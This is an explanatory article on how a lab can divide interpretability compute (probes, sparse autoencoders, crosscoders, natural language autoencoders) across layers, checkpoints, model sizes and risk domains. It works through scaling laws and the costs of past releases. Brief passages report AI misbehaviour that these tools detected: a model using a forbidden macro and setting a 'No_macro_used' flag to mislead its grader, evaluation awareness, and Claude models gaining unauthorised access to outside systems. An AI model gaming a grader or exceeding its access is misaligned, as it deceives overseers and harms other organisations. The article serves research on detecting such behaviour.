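# Budgeting Interpretability Compute Across a Model and Its Development

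## What has to be budgeted, and why it cannot all be examined

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model while it works. Researchers examine the numbers a neural network computes on the way to an answer and try to match them to concepts that a person can recognise. Developers of large language models use interpretability methods to look for problems that a model's answers may not reveal, such as deception or unstated awareness that it is being tested. Every method uses computing time, some a great deal, and most also take up trained researchers' time.

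A lab that wants to use interpretability methods has to decide where to look. Its model has dozens of layers, training leaves behind many checkpoints (copies of the model saved at successive points), and the lab has probably trained the model in several sizes. The lab also has a fixed number of staff and GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor used for one hour). No published study works out the best way to divide such a budget across a whole model and its development. There is evidence on separate parts of the problem, which a lab has to combine using its own judgement.

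### Layers, activations and features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, each token starts as a list of numbers that passes through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this list the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. After any layer, the stream is the sum of the token's original numbers and everything the layers so far have added. One part of each layer, attention, moves information from the streams of earlier tokens into the current one. After the last layer, the model uses the stream to predict the next token.

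The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), a study of how attention brings hidden information into a form the model can put into words, reports 62 layers for gemma-4-31B-it, an open model from Google. An activation is the list of numbers a model produces at one layer for one token, so each token produces 62 activations in the Gemma model's residual stream alone.

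An activation made up of 10,000 numbers is a point in a 10,000-dimensional space. A feature is a direction in that space that corresponds to a recognisable concept, and the further the point lies along the direction, the more strongly the concept is present. The space can hold more than 10,000 features because, although only 10,000 directions can be at exact right angles to each other, far more can be at almost right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks use these extra directions. In one experiment, a network had to represent five features in two dimensions. It kept only the two most important when all the features were active most of the time, but stored more than two, in overlapping directions, when each feature was rarely active.

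Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. One active feature makes its near neighbours look slightly active too, but this interference stays low because rare features are seldom active at the same time. Superposition also means that single numbers in an activation usually have no clear meaning, so a tool for reading the model has to separate the directions first. A tool meant to find all of them has to learn many more directions than the stream has dimensions.

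### What the tools take in and give out

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to detect one chosen property. It takes a text's activations at one layer and outputs a score, which the user compares with a threshold. The simplest kind multiplies each token's activation by a learned list of weights and averages the results over all the tokens. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a middle layer of Google's Gemini to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe detects only the property it was trained on, and someone has to supply labelled examples of that property first.

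A sparse autoencoder (SAE) converts an activation into a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. It then rebuilds the activation as a constant plus the sum of all the fᵢdᵢ, where fᵢ is the strength of feature i and dᵢ is its direction. Training jointly reduces the reconstruction loss (how far the rebuilt activation is from the original) and a penalty on the total strength of the features in use. No one specifies which concepts the features should represent. The set of features the SAE learns is its dictionary, and the number of features is the dictionary's width. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token.

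A crosscoder extends the same idea to several layers. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that takes in a token's activations from many layers at once, produces one shared list of feature strengths, and rebuilds all the activations from that list. A concept that persists through ten layers then appears once, whereas ten separate SAEs would each have to learn it. Researchers can also feed a crosscoder the activations of two models, or two checkpoints of one model, to see which features they share and which belong to only one. Sharing features in this way takes extra compute in training.

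A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into a short text about it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a pair of language models that both begin as copies of the model under study. The first writes the text, and the second produces an activation from the text alone. Training rewards the pair when this activation is close to the original. The text is easy to read but not always true. It sometimes mentions details that the original document does not contain, so the researchers give more weight to themes that recur over several tokens than to any single claim.

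### What costs money and time

The bill for any of these tools has six items.

- Activation harvesting, which means running text through the model in order to record its activations. Even a tiny probe needs this, and the cost grows with the model and the length of the text. Kramár and colleagues left long documents out of their probes' training data, because including them raised training costs more than tenfold for similar results.
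- Storage. Suppose the residual stream has 10,000 dimensions and each number takes two bytes. One layer's activations for a billion tokens then fill 20 terabytes, and those of 60 layers fill 1.2 petabytes.
- Training the tool. The simplest probe has one weight per dimension of the stream. An NLA consists of two language models.
- Labelling. For a probe this comes before training, as a set of examples. For an SAE it comes afterwards, when someone has to find out what each feature responds to. About 65% of the features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, which still leaves almost 12 million to label. Language models can do much of this work; Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus score how well descriptions of features matched the text that activated them.
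- Running the tool on new text, each time somebody wants to examine some.
- People's time. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the NLA work, concedes that the output of SAEs and similar tools still needs careful interpretation by trained researchers. NLA text takes less expertise to read, though somebody has to check it against other evidence.

Building a tool takes compute once for every layer, checkpoint and model size that needs its own copy. Running it takes compute on every token, and the amount differs enormously between tools. A model in use already computes its activations, so a probe adds only a small calculation. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes use less than a ten-thousandth of the compute needed to have a language model classify the same requests. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation it reads. Covering a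 10,000-token transcript would therefore take about five million tokens of explanation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider full coverage impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. When they measured evaluation awareness, a model's internal recognition that it is being tested, they sampled 50 tokens from each response.

Which tool takes the fewest resources depends on how many questions the lab has and how often it will ask them. Templeton and colleagues argue that after a dictionary is trained once, finding the feature for a new concept usually takes one or a few well-chosen prompts, whereas each new probe may need its own dataset. A dictionary therefore suits a lab that has many questions or doesn't know them in advance, while a probe suits a lab that wants to ask one known question of every user request.

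Examining everything in a model is not feasible. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that their dictionaries were orders of magnitude short of all the features in the one layer they studied. They wrote that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training the model had. That was a 2024 judgement about the SAEs of the time, and more efficient methods could change it. Simpler tools have a similar problem. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) deals with lenses, which translate an activation into the next-token prediction it points towards. Standard lenses at several points in every layer of a large model can together be comparable in size to the model.

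Released tools show the same pressure. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs for three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model. The smallest has 1.7 billion parameters and 28 layers. Covering three sites in each layer required 84 dictionaries, before any variation in width or sparsity. They gave the 4-billion-parameter model the same layer-by-layer coverage, but for the 8-billion-parameter model they released dictionaries only for the residual stream in layers 0 to 8. All three models are small compared with those the leading labs sell.

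### From pretraining to incident investigation

A model changes as it moves through development, and so does what a lab can usefully examine.

Development starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token over a large body of text. The lab saves checkpoints along the way and can compare them to see when a concept first appears. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) does this by using crosscoders to track features across checkpoints.

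Fine-tuning then trains the model on examples of the responses its developers want. The natural thing to examine is how this changes the model. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues start with an SAE trained on the model before fine-tuning, then fine-tune the SAE as well, so that changes in its features reveal changes in the model. Interpretability can also help find faulty training data. Early checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or Arabic, and NLA explanations mentioned the foreign language well before the model used it. This led researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

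In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success, and it may learn to earn the reward by cheating. A lab could watch for this during the run or check the transcripts later. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rule out using NLAs to read every token of a production run, but suggest that probes or SAEs might scale that far. Using NLAs on selected transcripts afterward is feasible. In one transcript from the training of Claude Mythos Preview, the model used a macro despite instructions not to, and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. Its written output gave no reason, but the NLA text described the variable as a way to mislead a grader.

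Pre-release auditors examine a finished or nearly finished model under a deadline, often starting with vague questions. They can use compute-intensive tools because they read few transcripts. The blog Astral Codex Ten recounts how Anthropic used several kinds of tools on Mythos Preview. A probe registered evaluation awareness in 8 to 17% of cases, depending on the test. SAE features for security risks and unsafe code were active when the model took overly aggressive actions, yet suppressing them made it more aggressive, apparently because it also used those features to hold back. After finding a relevant feature, auditors still had to establish what it did.

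Deployment reverses these conditions. The volume of text is huge, and the question is fixed in advance. Google has put probes that detect cyber misuse into the public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues also tested having the probe decide the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones to a language model.

After an incident, investigators have a handful of transcripts and an open question. Anthropic has published an alignment assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. This kind of work does not require stored activations. If a lab has kept the transcript and the exact version of the model, it can run the text through the model again and collect activations from any layer. Agents' transcripts are often long, so investigators using an NLA still have to choose which passages to examine.

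### The four axes of choice

Across all these stages, a lab chooses which layers, checkpoints, model sizes and risk domains to examine. A risk domain is a class of harm to look for, such as biological misuse, cyber misuse, deception, or reward hacking (earning reward by cheating at the task).

Layer numbers do not carry over between models, so researchers usually compare layers by depth, which is a layer's position as a fraction of the whole stack. Layer 37 of gemma-4-31B-it is at a depth of 0.60, which in GPT-3 falls near layer 58. The right layer also depends on the purpose. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* reports that the places where a behaviour is most visible are not necessarily the best places to intervene.

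With 60 layers, 20 checkpoints, 3 model sizes and 4 risk domains, there are 14,400 combinations to examine, and a lab that relied on probes alone would need a separate probe for each. One SAE dictionary can serve all four domains, which reduces the number of tools to 3,600, but each dictionary takes far more compute than a probe, and the lab would still have to search it once for each domain. In practice, a lab can examine only a small sample of these combinations and has to assume that the rest are similar.

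No published study optimises over all four axes. Templeton and colleagues solved a smaller allocation problem by fitting scaling laws to decide how to split a fixed amount of compute between more features and longer training. They did this for a single layer of a single finished model. They picked the layer beforehand, reasoning that the middle of the model was likely to contain interesting, abstract features and that the residual stream required less compute than the alternative.

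## What theory and scaling laws say about cost

Before training a dictionary, a lab can estimate the compute it will need using only the size of the model, the size of the dictionary and the amount of text. Researchers count compute in FLOPs, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.

### The cost of one dictionary

A forward pass is one run of the model over some text. For each token, every parameter in use takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N active parameters needs about 2N FLOPs per token. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of the network, so N counts only the parameters in that part. The estimate leaves out a part of attention that takes more compute per token as texts get longer.

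Training adds a backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change and takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass. Pretraining on D tokens therefore uses about 6ND FLOPs.

The same reasoning gives the compute needed to train an SAE with m features on a stream of d dimensions. The encoder, which computes the feature strengths, and the decoder, which rebuilds the activation, have dm weights each. The forward pass takes 4dm FLOPs per token and the backward pass 8dm, for a total of 12dm. This total assumes a dense SAE, which carries out every multiplication even though nearly all the strengths are zero. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), by Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, describes software that skips the zeros. Only the encoder's forward pass, which takes 2dm, has to stay dense, because the SAE must compute every strength to find the largest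 ones. Skipping the zeros therefore reduces compute by a factor of six at most.

A hypothetical model has 60 layers, a 10,000-dimensional residual stream and 70 billion parameters, all active. Its developer pretrained it on 15 trillion tokens. The developer trains dense SAEs with one million features each on 10 billion tokens, and stores every activation at two bytes per number.

| | One layer | Sixty layers |
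|---|---|---|
| Activation harvesting | 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs | 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs |
| SAE training | 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs | 7.2 × 10²² FLOPs |
| Storage | 200 terabytes | 12 petabytes |
| Compute as a share of pretraining | 0.04% | 1.2% |

Harvesting takes the same amount of compute in both columns because one forward pass computes the activations of every layer. Storage and SAE training grow with each layer added. At one layer, harvesting takes slightly more compute than training the SAE, while at sixty layers it makes up about 2% of the total. The lab can share one forward pass across all sixty layers only if it records them in the same run. If it later adds a layer whose activations it did not store, it has to run a new forward pass.

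In general, dictionaries for ℓ layers and T tokens take T × (2N + 12dmℓ) FLOPs. Dividing by 6ND gives their cost as a share of pretraining:

(T/D) × (1/3 + P/N)

Here P is 2dmℓ, the number of weights in all the dictionaries combined. The sixty dictionaries in the example have 1.2 trillion weights, 17 times as many as the model itself. Training them still takes far less compute than pretraining, because they train on 1,500 times less text. But compute grows with width, and at 34 million features per layer, the width of the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, training would take about 39% of pretraining compute on the same amount of text.

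### How much better a dictionary gets with more compute

OpenAI's researchers measured this in 2024, on a model that is now several generations old. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-4's residual stream at a single layer, at a depth of 5/6, using passages of 64 tokens. Their SAEs keep the k strongest features for each token and set the others to zero, so k fixes the number of active features directly. For each compute budget the researchers looked for the lowest reconstruction loss they could reach, whether or not the SAE had finished learning. The results fitted this curve:

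L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

C is the compute as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. L is the squared error of the rebuilt activations divided by the squared error from always guessing the average activation, so a loss of 0.24 leaves 24% of the variation unexplained. Extra compute does not lower the loss below 0.09, and the part above 0.09 is the reducible loss. The researchers suspect this limit exists because activations contain some noise with no structure to learn.

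| Compute, C | Loss, L | Reducible part | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.31 | 0.22 | Inside the plotted range |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.24 | 0.15 | Upper end of the plotted range |
| 10⁻³ | 0.19 | 0.10 | Extrapolated a hundredfold |

The plot of the fit covers budgets from about 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, and the smallest SAEs were off the trend. Returns diminish steeply. Using ten times the compute removes 18% of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes roughly 3,800 times the compute.

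Gao and colleagues also let a set of SAEs train until they stopped improving, and fitted the final loss to width and sparsity together. With the constants rounded, their joint law is:

L(m, k) = 0.61 × k^0.26 × m^(−0.017 − 0.042 ln k) + 0.27 × k^(−0.085)

The exponent on the dictionary width m depends on k, the number of features active per token, so widening a dictionary helps more when k is larger. Doubling the width cuts the reducible loss by about 11% when k is 32 and by about 16% when k is 256. The loss floor, 0.27 × k^(−0.085), falls from 0.20 to 0.17 over the same range of k. The law applies only while k is small compared with d, the number of dimensions in the activation, because reconstructing the activation becomes trivial as k approaches d.

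Wider dictionaries also need more text before they stop improving. For GPT-4, the number of tokens grew roughly as m^0.65, where m is the dictionary width, so training compute grew roughly as m^1.65, or about 3.1 times for each doubling of width. The researchers expect the token trend to break eventually, because if text kept growing more slowly than width, each feature would end up with almost no training signal.

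### Spreading a fixed budget over many layers

The curve gives a first estimate of how much loss rises when a lab spreads its SAE-training budget over more layers. Suppose a lab splits a fixed budget C equally over 60 layers. Each layer receives C/60, and its reducible loss is higher by a factor of 60^0.084, or about 1.41, than if it had received the whole budget. With a total budget of 10⁻⁵, the loss would be 0.24 for a single layer or 0.30 for each of sixty. The lab gives up about six percentage points of explained variation at one layer and gains dictionaries for 59 others. Harvesting activations does not invalidate the comparison, since the sixty SAEs share a forward pass and each trains on less text than the single large one would.

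The penalty stays mild even for much wider splits. For the 3,600 dictionaries counted earlier, one for each combination of layer, checkpoint and model size, the factor is 3,600^0.084, or about 2. But these dictionaries can't all share the same forward passes, because every checkpoint and every model size needs its own. Each dictionary's budget would also fall near the bottom of the range the researchers plotted, where the fit was poor.

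This analysis applies one layer's curve to the rest of the model. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports similar trends in a four-layer transformer but notes that the details probably depend on the model and the layer. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers, Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction loss was lowest in the early layers and rose through most of the network, yet SAEs on early layers needed noticeably more tokens to converge. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained equally large SAEs at three layers of Meta's Llama-3.1 8B. The SAEs captured 71% of the variation at layer 5, 68% at layer 15 and 70% at layer 25. A three-point spread would hardly change the case for breadth. But neither group measured how fast the loss falls with compute at each layer, and the factor of 1.41 depends entirely on that rate.

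A more serious problem is that low reconstruction loss does not make a dictionary useful. Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with reconstructions from their largest SAE, which had 16 million features. GPT-4's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of its compute. The same SAE scores 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares the increase in prediction loss with the increase from setting the activations to zero. They also note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly and reveal nothing about the model. They consider it arguably unprincipled to compare losses between SAEs of different widths, since a wider dictionary has an easier task.

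Loss is still somewhat useful as a guide to feature quality. In the same study, wider dictionaries generally did better on tests of feature quality, such as whether a single feature could pick out a known property like the language of a text. Templeton and colleagues found that low loss tended to go with interpretable features, as long as the sparsity penalty stayed the same. These results support using loss to choose between similar SAEs at one layer. They give much weaker support for using it to divide compute between layers, because equally good reconstructions at two layers may differ in how much they help with a safety question.

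### Why rare concepts need wide dictionaries

Splitting the budget also makes each dictionary narrower, and most of this effect doesn't show up in the average loss. SAE compute is proportional to width times training length, so if both shrink equally, a sixty-way split leaves each layer with about an eighth of the features and an eighth of the training text. Templeton and colleagues found that the best width grows somewhat faster with compute than the best training length, so width would shrink slightly more than this.

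*Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, found that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the model were less likely to have features for concepts that are rarely mentioned in text. The model could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the SAE with 34 million features. To study what determines whether a concept gets its own feature, they examined chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. They chose concepts with unambiguous one-word names and counted how often each name appeared in text resembling the SAE's training data. Frequently mentioned elements almost always had a feature, and rarely mentioned ones usually did not.

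In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working features, meaning those that still fire. The largest dictionary had about 12 million working features, so this cut-off was near one mention per 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a dictionary would need about a billion working features to have an even chance of including a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

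Templeton and colleagues add that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of a concept to learn it, the text it needs grows in proportion to its width. Compute then grows with the square of the width. For the made-up model above, scaling up from one million features on 10 billion tokens to a billion features on 10 trillion tokens would take about 190 times the compute of pretraining, for a single layer. If the text grew only as m^0.65, as it did for GPT-4, it would take about 17 times. Skipping the zeros could cut either figure by a factor of up to six. Under all of these assumptions, a dictionary that gives a separate feature to every very rare concept takes more compute than pretraining the model.

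A combination of other features can sometimes identify a concept that has no feature of its own. For example, features for large cities that are not capitals and for places in New York State, active together, are enough to identify New York City. How often a concept appears also depends on the training text, so a lab that cares about biological weapons could train its SAE on text with a far higher share of biology than the web has. In support, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of the field, cites a result that SAEs trained on chats had a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on pretraining text generally lacked one. It is unclear how far such targeting can go. The Claude dictionaries were trained on text that closely resembled the model's own pretraining text, so the study could not separate the effect of a concept's frequency in the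 SAE's training text from the effect of its frequency in the model's.

A theoretical model explains the link with frequency and suggests how it could fail. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) models SAE training as allocating a limited number of slots, m. If every concept is a single direction, the loss is lowest when each slot goes to the next most common concept. If the i-th most common concept also occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), the loss falls as m^(−α), a power law like those seen in practice.

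Some concepts, however, may take up several dimensions, with their points arranged in a circle, for example. In a toy experiment, SAEs kept lowering their loss by covering a circle with dozens of slots, each of which covered a short arc. Suppose the loss on such a concept falls as n^(−β) when it receives n slots. When β is smaller than α, an SAE can lower its loss more by adding slots to common concepts of this kind than by giving any to rare ones. In one simulation with a single such concept, an SAE with 100 million slots found only 3 million concepts.

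Michaud and colleagues could not establish whether real models behave like this. When the points in their toy data also varied in distance from the centre, extra slots soon stopped helping and the problem disappeared. If the problem does occur in real models, wider dictionaries will find fewer rare concepts than the Claude results imply.

### Reusing stored activations

Storage grows with every layer, but a lab may not need to store a new activation for every training step. Koriagin and colleagues distinguish the total number of activations an SAE trains on from the number of different ones. In 96 runs, they trained SAEs with about 16,000 to 128,000 features on layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B, using 128 million to 1.28 billion training tokens. In each case, they varied the stored set from the full number of activations down to 1/128 of it, and reused the set until training ended.

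Quality rose quickly as small sets of activations grew, then levelled off. With 1.28 billion training tokens, the narrowest dictionary came within half a percentage point of its best explained variation using 20 million different activations, each used 64 times. This cut storage from 10.5 terabytes to 164 gigabytes. The widest dictionary needed 160 million different activations, which cut storage eightfold. At this budget, each doubling of the width roughly doubled the number of different activations needed.

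The researchers describe the value of repetition with an effective number of activations:

N_eff = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

U is the number of different activations, and R is how many extra times the SAE trains on each one. While R is well below the constant R*, a repeat is worth almost as much as a new activation. Far above R*, repeats add almost nothing. Doubling the dictionary's width lowers R* by about 31%, so wide dictionaries benefit less from repetition. Returns from repetition also levelled off at layers 5 and 25, in three sizes of Qwen3, and with mathematical text and Python code. The mathematical text needed a set twice as large as the code did. Each setting in the main grid was run only once, and there are no error bars.

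How much compute replay saves depends on how many layers the lab covers. If the rule extends to a million features, about eight times the widest dictionary in the study, each layer of the made-up model would need roughly 1.25 billion stored activations for 10 billion training tokens. Storage for sixty layers would drop from 12 petabytes to 1.5. Total compute for one layer would fall by almost half, because the lab would run the model on an eighth of the text. For sixty layers it would fall by less than 2%, because nearly all of the compute goes to training the SAEs. The compute figures are counts of operations, and Koriagin and colleagues did not measure running times.

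Replaying stored activations cannot supply a concept that is missing from them. If activations were independent samples, a concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens would have an 82% chance of being absent from a set of 20 million. The gap would barely affect an average over all activations. Labs that store less should therefore choose the text more carefully, especially for a rare risk domain.

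Individual features also seem to settle later than reconstruction does. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was usually very close to the reference by 25 million. But for one type of SAE on Google's Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that pointed in nearly the same direction as their nearest counterpart in the reference SAE was 2% at 5 million activations, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million.

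Full agreement is unrealistic, because earlier work found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random seeds also learn substantially different features. Ghosh and colleagues used each activation once, so they did not test replay directly, but their results are still relevant to how large a lab's stored set should be. A small set may be enough to survey what a layer contains. A lab that wants to build a monitor on a particular feature should first check that the feature reappears when it retrains the SAE on more data.

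### Whether larger models are relatively more expensive to examine

A dictionary for a larger model takes more compute, but for a lab's budget it matters more whether that compute grows faster than the model does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* leaves this open, and notes that nobody had publicly applied dictionary methods to every part of a model.

A standard transformer has about 12d² parameters per layer, so if every layer has a dictionary, the ratio P/N is about m/(6d), regardless of the number of layers. How the relative cost scales therefore depends on how fast the necessary width m grows compared with the stream's dimension d, and how fast the SAE's text T grows compared with the pretraining text D.

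Suppose that T grows in proportion to m, D grows in proportion to N, and d grows as the cube root of N, as happens when developers add layers and dimensions at the same rate. The compute needed for wide dictionaries, as a share of pretraining compute, then scales as m²/N^(4/3). This share falls with model size if the necessary width grows more slowly than N^(2/3), and rises if it grows faster. For a model a thousand times larger, the share would be smaller if the model needed fewer than 100 times as many features. If the amount of pretraining text stayed the same, that limit would be about three times as many.

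Measurements of the necessary width are scarce. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on a series of models that share GPT-4's design, with 32 active features per token throughout. Larger models needed more features to reach the same loss, and their loss fell more slowly as the dictionaries widened. This makes it more plausible that relative compute rises with model size, but it does not show whether the necessary width grows faster or slower than N^(2/3). The comparison also assumes equal reconstruction quality, while a lab might accept a poorer reconstruction that still contains the features it needs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* suggests training models to be easier to decompose from the start, so that a developer does not have to spend compute on both a model and its dictionaries.

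## What completed runs have cost

Accounts of completed runs show how well these formulas match actual costs. Most developers publish only some of their costs, and the fullest account is one of the oldest.

### Dictionaries for every layer

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) describes the training of SAEs for Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. The SAEs cover every layer of the models with 2 and 9 billion parameters at three sites: the residual stream, the attention output, and the output of the MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. For the 27-billion-parameter model, they cover only three layers. The main release has more than 400 dictionaries with over 30 million features in total. Most dictionaries come in several versions with different sparsity, so there are over 2,000 SAEs in all.

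Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) used over 20% of GPT-3's training compute, according to Lieberum and colleagues. The release announcement gives the figure as about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B. By the 6ND rule, training took about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOPs for GPT-3 (175 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens) and about 4.4 × 10²³ for Gemma 2 9B (9.2 billion parameters, 8 trillion tokens), so both estimates come to roughly 6.5 × 10²² FLOPs. Google trained Gemma 2 9B to imitate a larger model's predictions, and the 15% figure excludes the compute used to produce them.

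The formula for dense SAEs gives a similar total, 6 × 10²² FLOPs. This is the sum of 12dm FLOPs per token over every width, site and layer in the release, with about five sparsity settings for each. By this estimate, training the SAEs took about 10% as much compute as pretraining for the 9B model and nearly half as much for the 2B model. The share is larger for the 2B model because its pretraining took about a fourteenth of the compute used for the 9B model, while its SAEs took about a third. About 30% of the total went to dictionaries with a million features, which cover only six layers. Harvesting activations with one pass of 8 billion tokens through the 9B model takes about 0.2% of the total.

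Storage was a bigger problem. At four bytes per number, 8 billion tokens of activations from one site in one layer of the 9B model fill about 100 tebibytes, and the whole project saved about 20 pebibytes. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. They also wanted to be able to retrain SAEs with different settings. Training a single SAE on the 9B model without delays meant reading more than a gibibyte per second from disk, so they built shared servers that fed the same data to several training jobs.

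A group at Fudan University in Shanghai made the opposite choice for *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), training 256 dictionaries across all 32 layers of Llama-3.1 8B. They generated activations on the fly, kept them in a buffer until the SAE had used them, and then discarded them. With this method, one A100 GPU is enough to train an SAE on a model of that size, whereas saving the activations first would have taken about 2 terabytes of disk space and a reading speed of 500 megabytes per second. The drawback is that training two dictionaries of different widths at the same site means generating the same activations twice. A forward pass through this model takes 1.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs per token, and training a dense SAE with 128,000 features takes 6.4 × 10⁹. If every such dictionary needs its own pass, generating activations makes up about 70% of the compute.

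Google's second release is much larger. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers every layer of all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both the pretrained and chat versions. According to Google DeepMind's announcement (*Gemma Scope 2*, 2025), the project stored about 110 petabytes, roughly five times as much as the first release, and trained over a trillion parameters. Neither document gives total compute.

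Even at this scale, the team did not apply its most demanding tools everywhere. It trained million-feature dictionaries only on the residual stream, at four layers (roughly 0.25, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.85 of the way through the model), and limited its crosscoders to the same four layers. Only the two smallest models have tools that link all their layers. The number of weights in these tools grows with the square of the number of layers. Software that skips zeros keeps the effective compute roughly proportional to the number of layers, but all the weights still have to fit in memory.

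McDougall and colleagues also saved training time by starting each multi-layer tool from finished single-layer SAEs, and each chat model's SAE from the SAE for the corresponding pretrained model. A lab that wants to follow a model through its development can use the second shortcut to avoid training a new SAE from scratch for every stage.

Releases from Alibaba have similar coverage but less detail about cost. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), by the company's Qwen team, presents 544 SAEs, two for every layer of seven models with up to 35 billion parameters. It describes the widths and training settings but does not report token counts, storage or compute. For the Qwen3 dictionaries that stop at layer 8 of the largest model, He, Wang and colleagues used 14 H20 GPUs and a 10-billion-token text sample, and held back a tenth of the sample for evaluation.

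Two smaller projects suggest how much compute an academic group might use. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026), which uses SAEs to choose training data, reports 116 A100-hours for one SAE on one layer of Qwen3-1.7B. *DLM-Scope* (2026) trained 36 SAEs on each of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 150 million tokens. Two of the models are diffusion language models, which fill in masked words over several rounds instead of generating text from left to right.

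### Harvesting from a trillion-parameter model

All these models are small by commercial standards. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes collecting activations from a much larger one, Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The engineers wanted activations from one layer for 3 billion tokens.

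1. They prepared all the text in advance, including any responses by the model, so that the model only had to read. A model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one at a time, which is much slower.
2. They ran the model on SGLang, open-source software for serving language models at high speed, and modified it to save activations.
3. The model is too large for one GPU, so eight share it and each computes part of every layer. The engineers recorded the residual stream at a point where the GPUs had just combined their results, which spared them from assembling the pieces later.
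4. They copied each activation to a spare area of GPU memory, so that the model could carry on without waiting. Separate processes then moved it to ordinary memory and to disk.
5. SGLang mixes tokens from unrelated documents and splits long documents into chunks. A final program therefore sorted the activations back into documents, labelled them and compressed them.

The run used ten nodes of eight GPUs, and each node processed 14,000 tokens per second. At that rate, 3 billion tokens took about six hours, or about 480 GPU-hours. Goodfire estimates that a more naive approach would have taken close to a week on the same hardware, which could mean more than 10,000 GPU-hours. The FLOP count is the same either way, so a budget in FLOPs can badly misestimate the GPU-hours a run needs.

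By the formulas above, the harvest's single pass over 3 billion tokens took about 0.006% of Kimi K2's pretraining compute. The model uses about 32 billion of its parameters for each token, and Moonshot pretrained it on 15.5 trillion tokens.

The compressed activations from one layer filled about 33 terabytes. Kimi K2 has 61 layers, so storing activations from all of them would take about 2 petabytes. The GPUs would do little extra arithmetic, but each node would need to write over 9 gigabytes per second to disk instead of about 150 megabytes. If the disks could not keep up, the GPUs would have to wait. Harvesting the layers one at a time would avoid this bottleneck but require running the forward pass 61 times, for a total of about 29,000 GPU-hours. Harvesting one layer at 20 checkpoints would take 9,600 GPU-hours.

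Goodfire then trained an SAE on the activations and used its features to steer the model's reasoning, but the account does not report how much compute the training took. By the formula, training a dense SAE with a million features would take about a third more compute than the harvest. Training one for each of the 61 layers would take about 0.5% of pretraining compute, or about 40,000 GPU-hours if the training ran as efficiently as the harvest did.

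### Training and running a natural language autoencoder

An NLA takes more compute to train because both of its parts are language models. The verbaliser, which writes the text, has the same architecture as the model under study and receives the activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt. The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one under study, so it is somewhat smaller.

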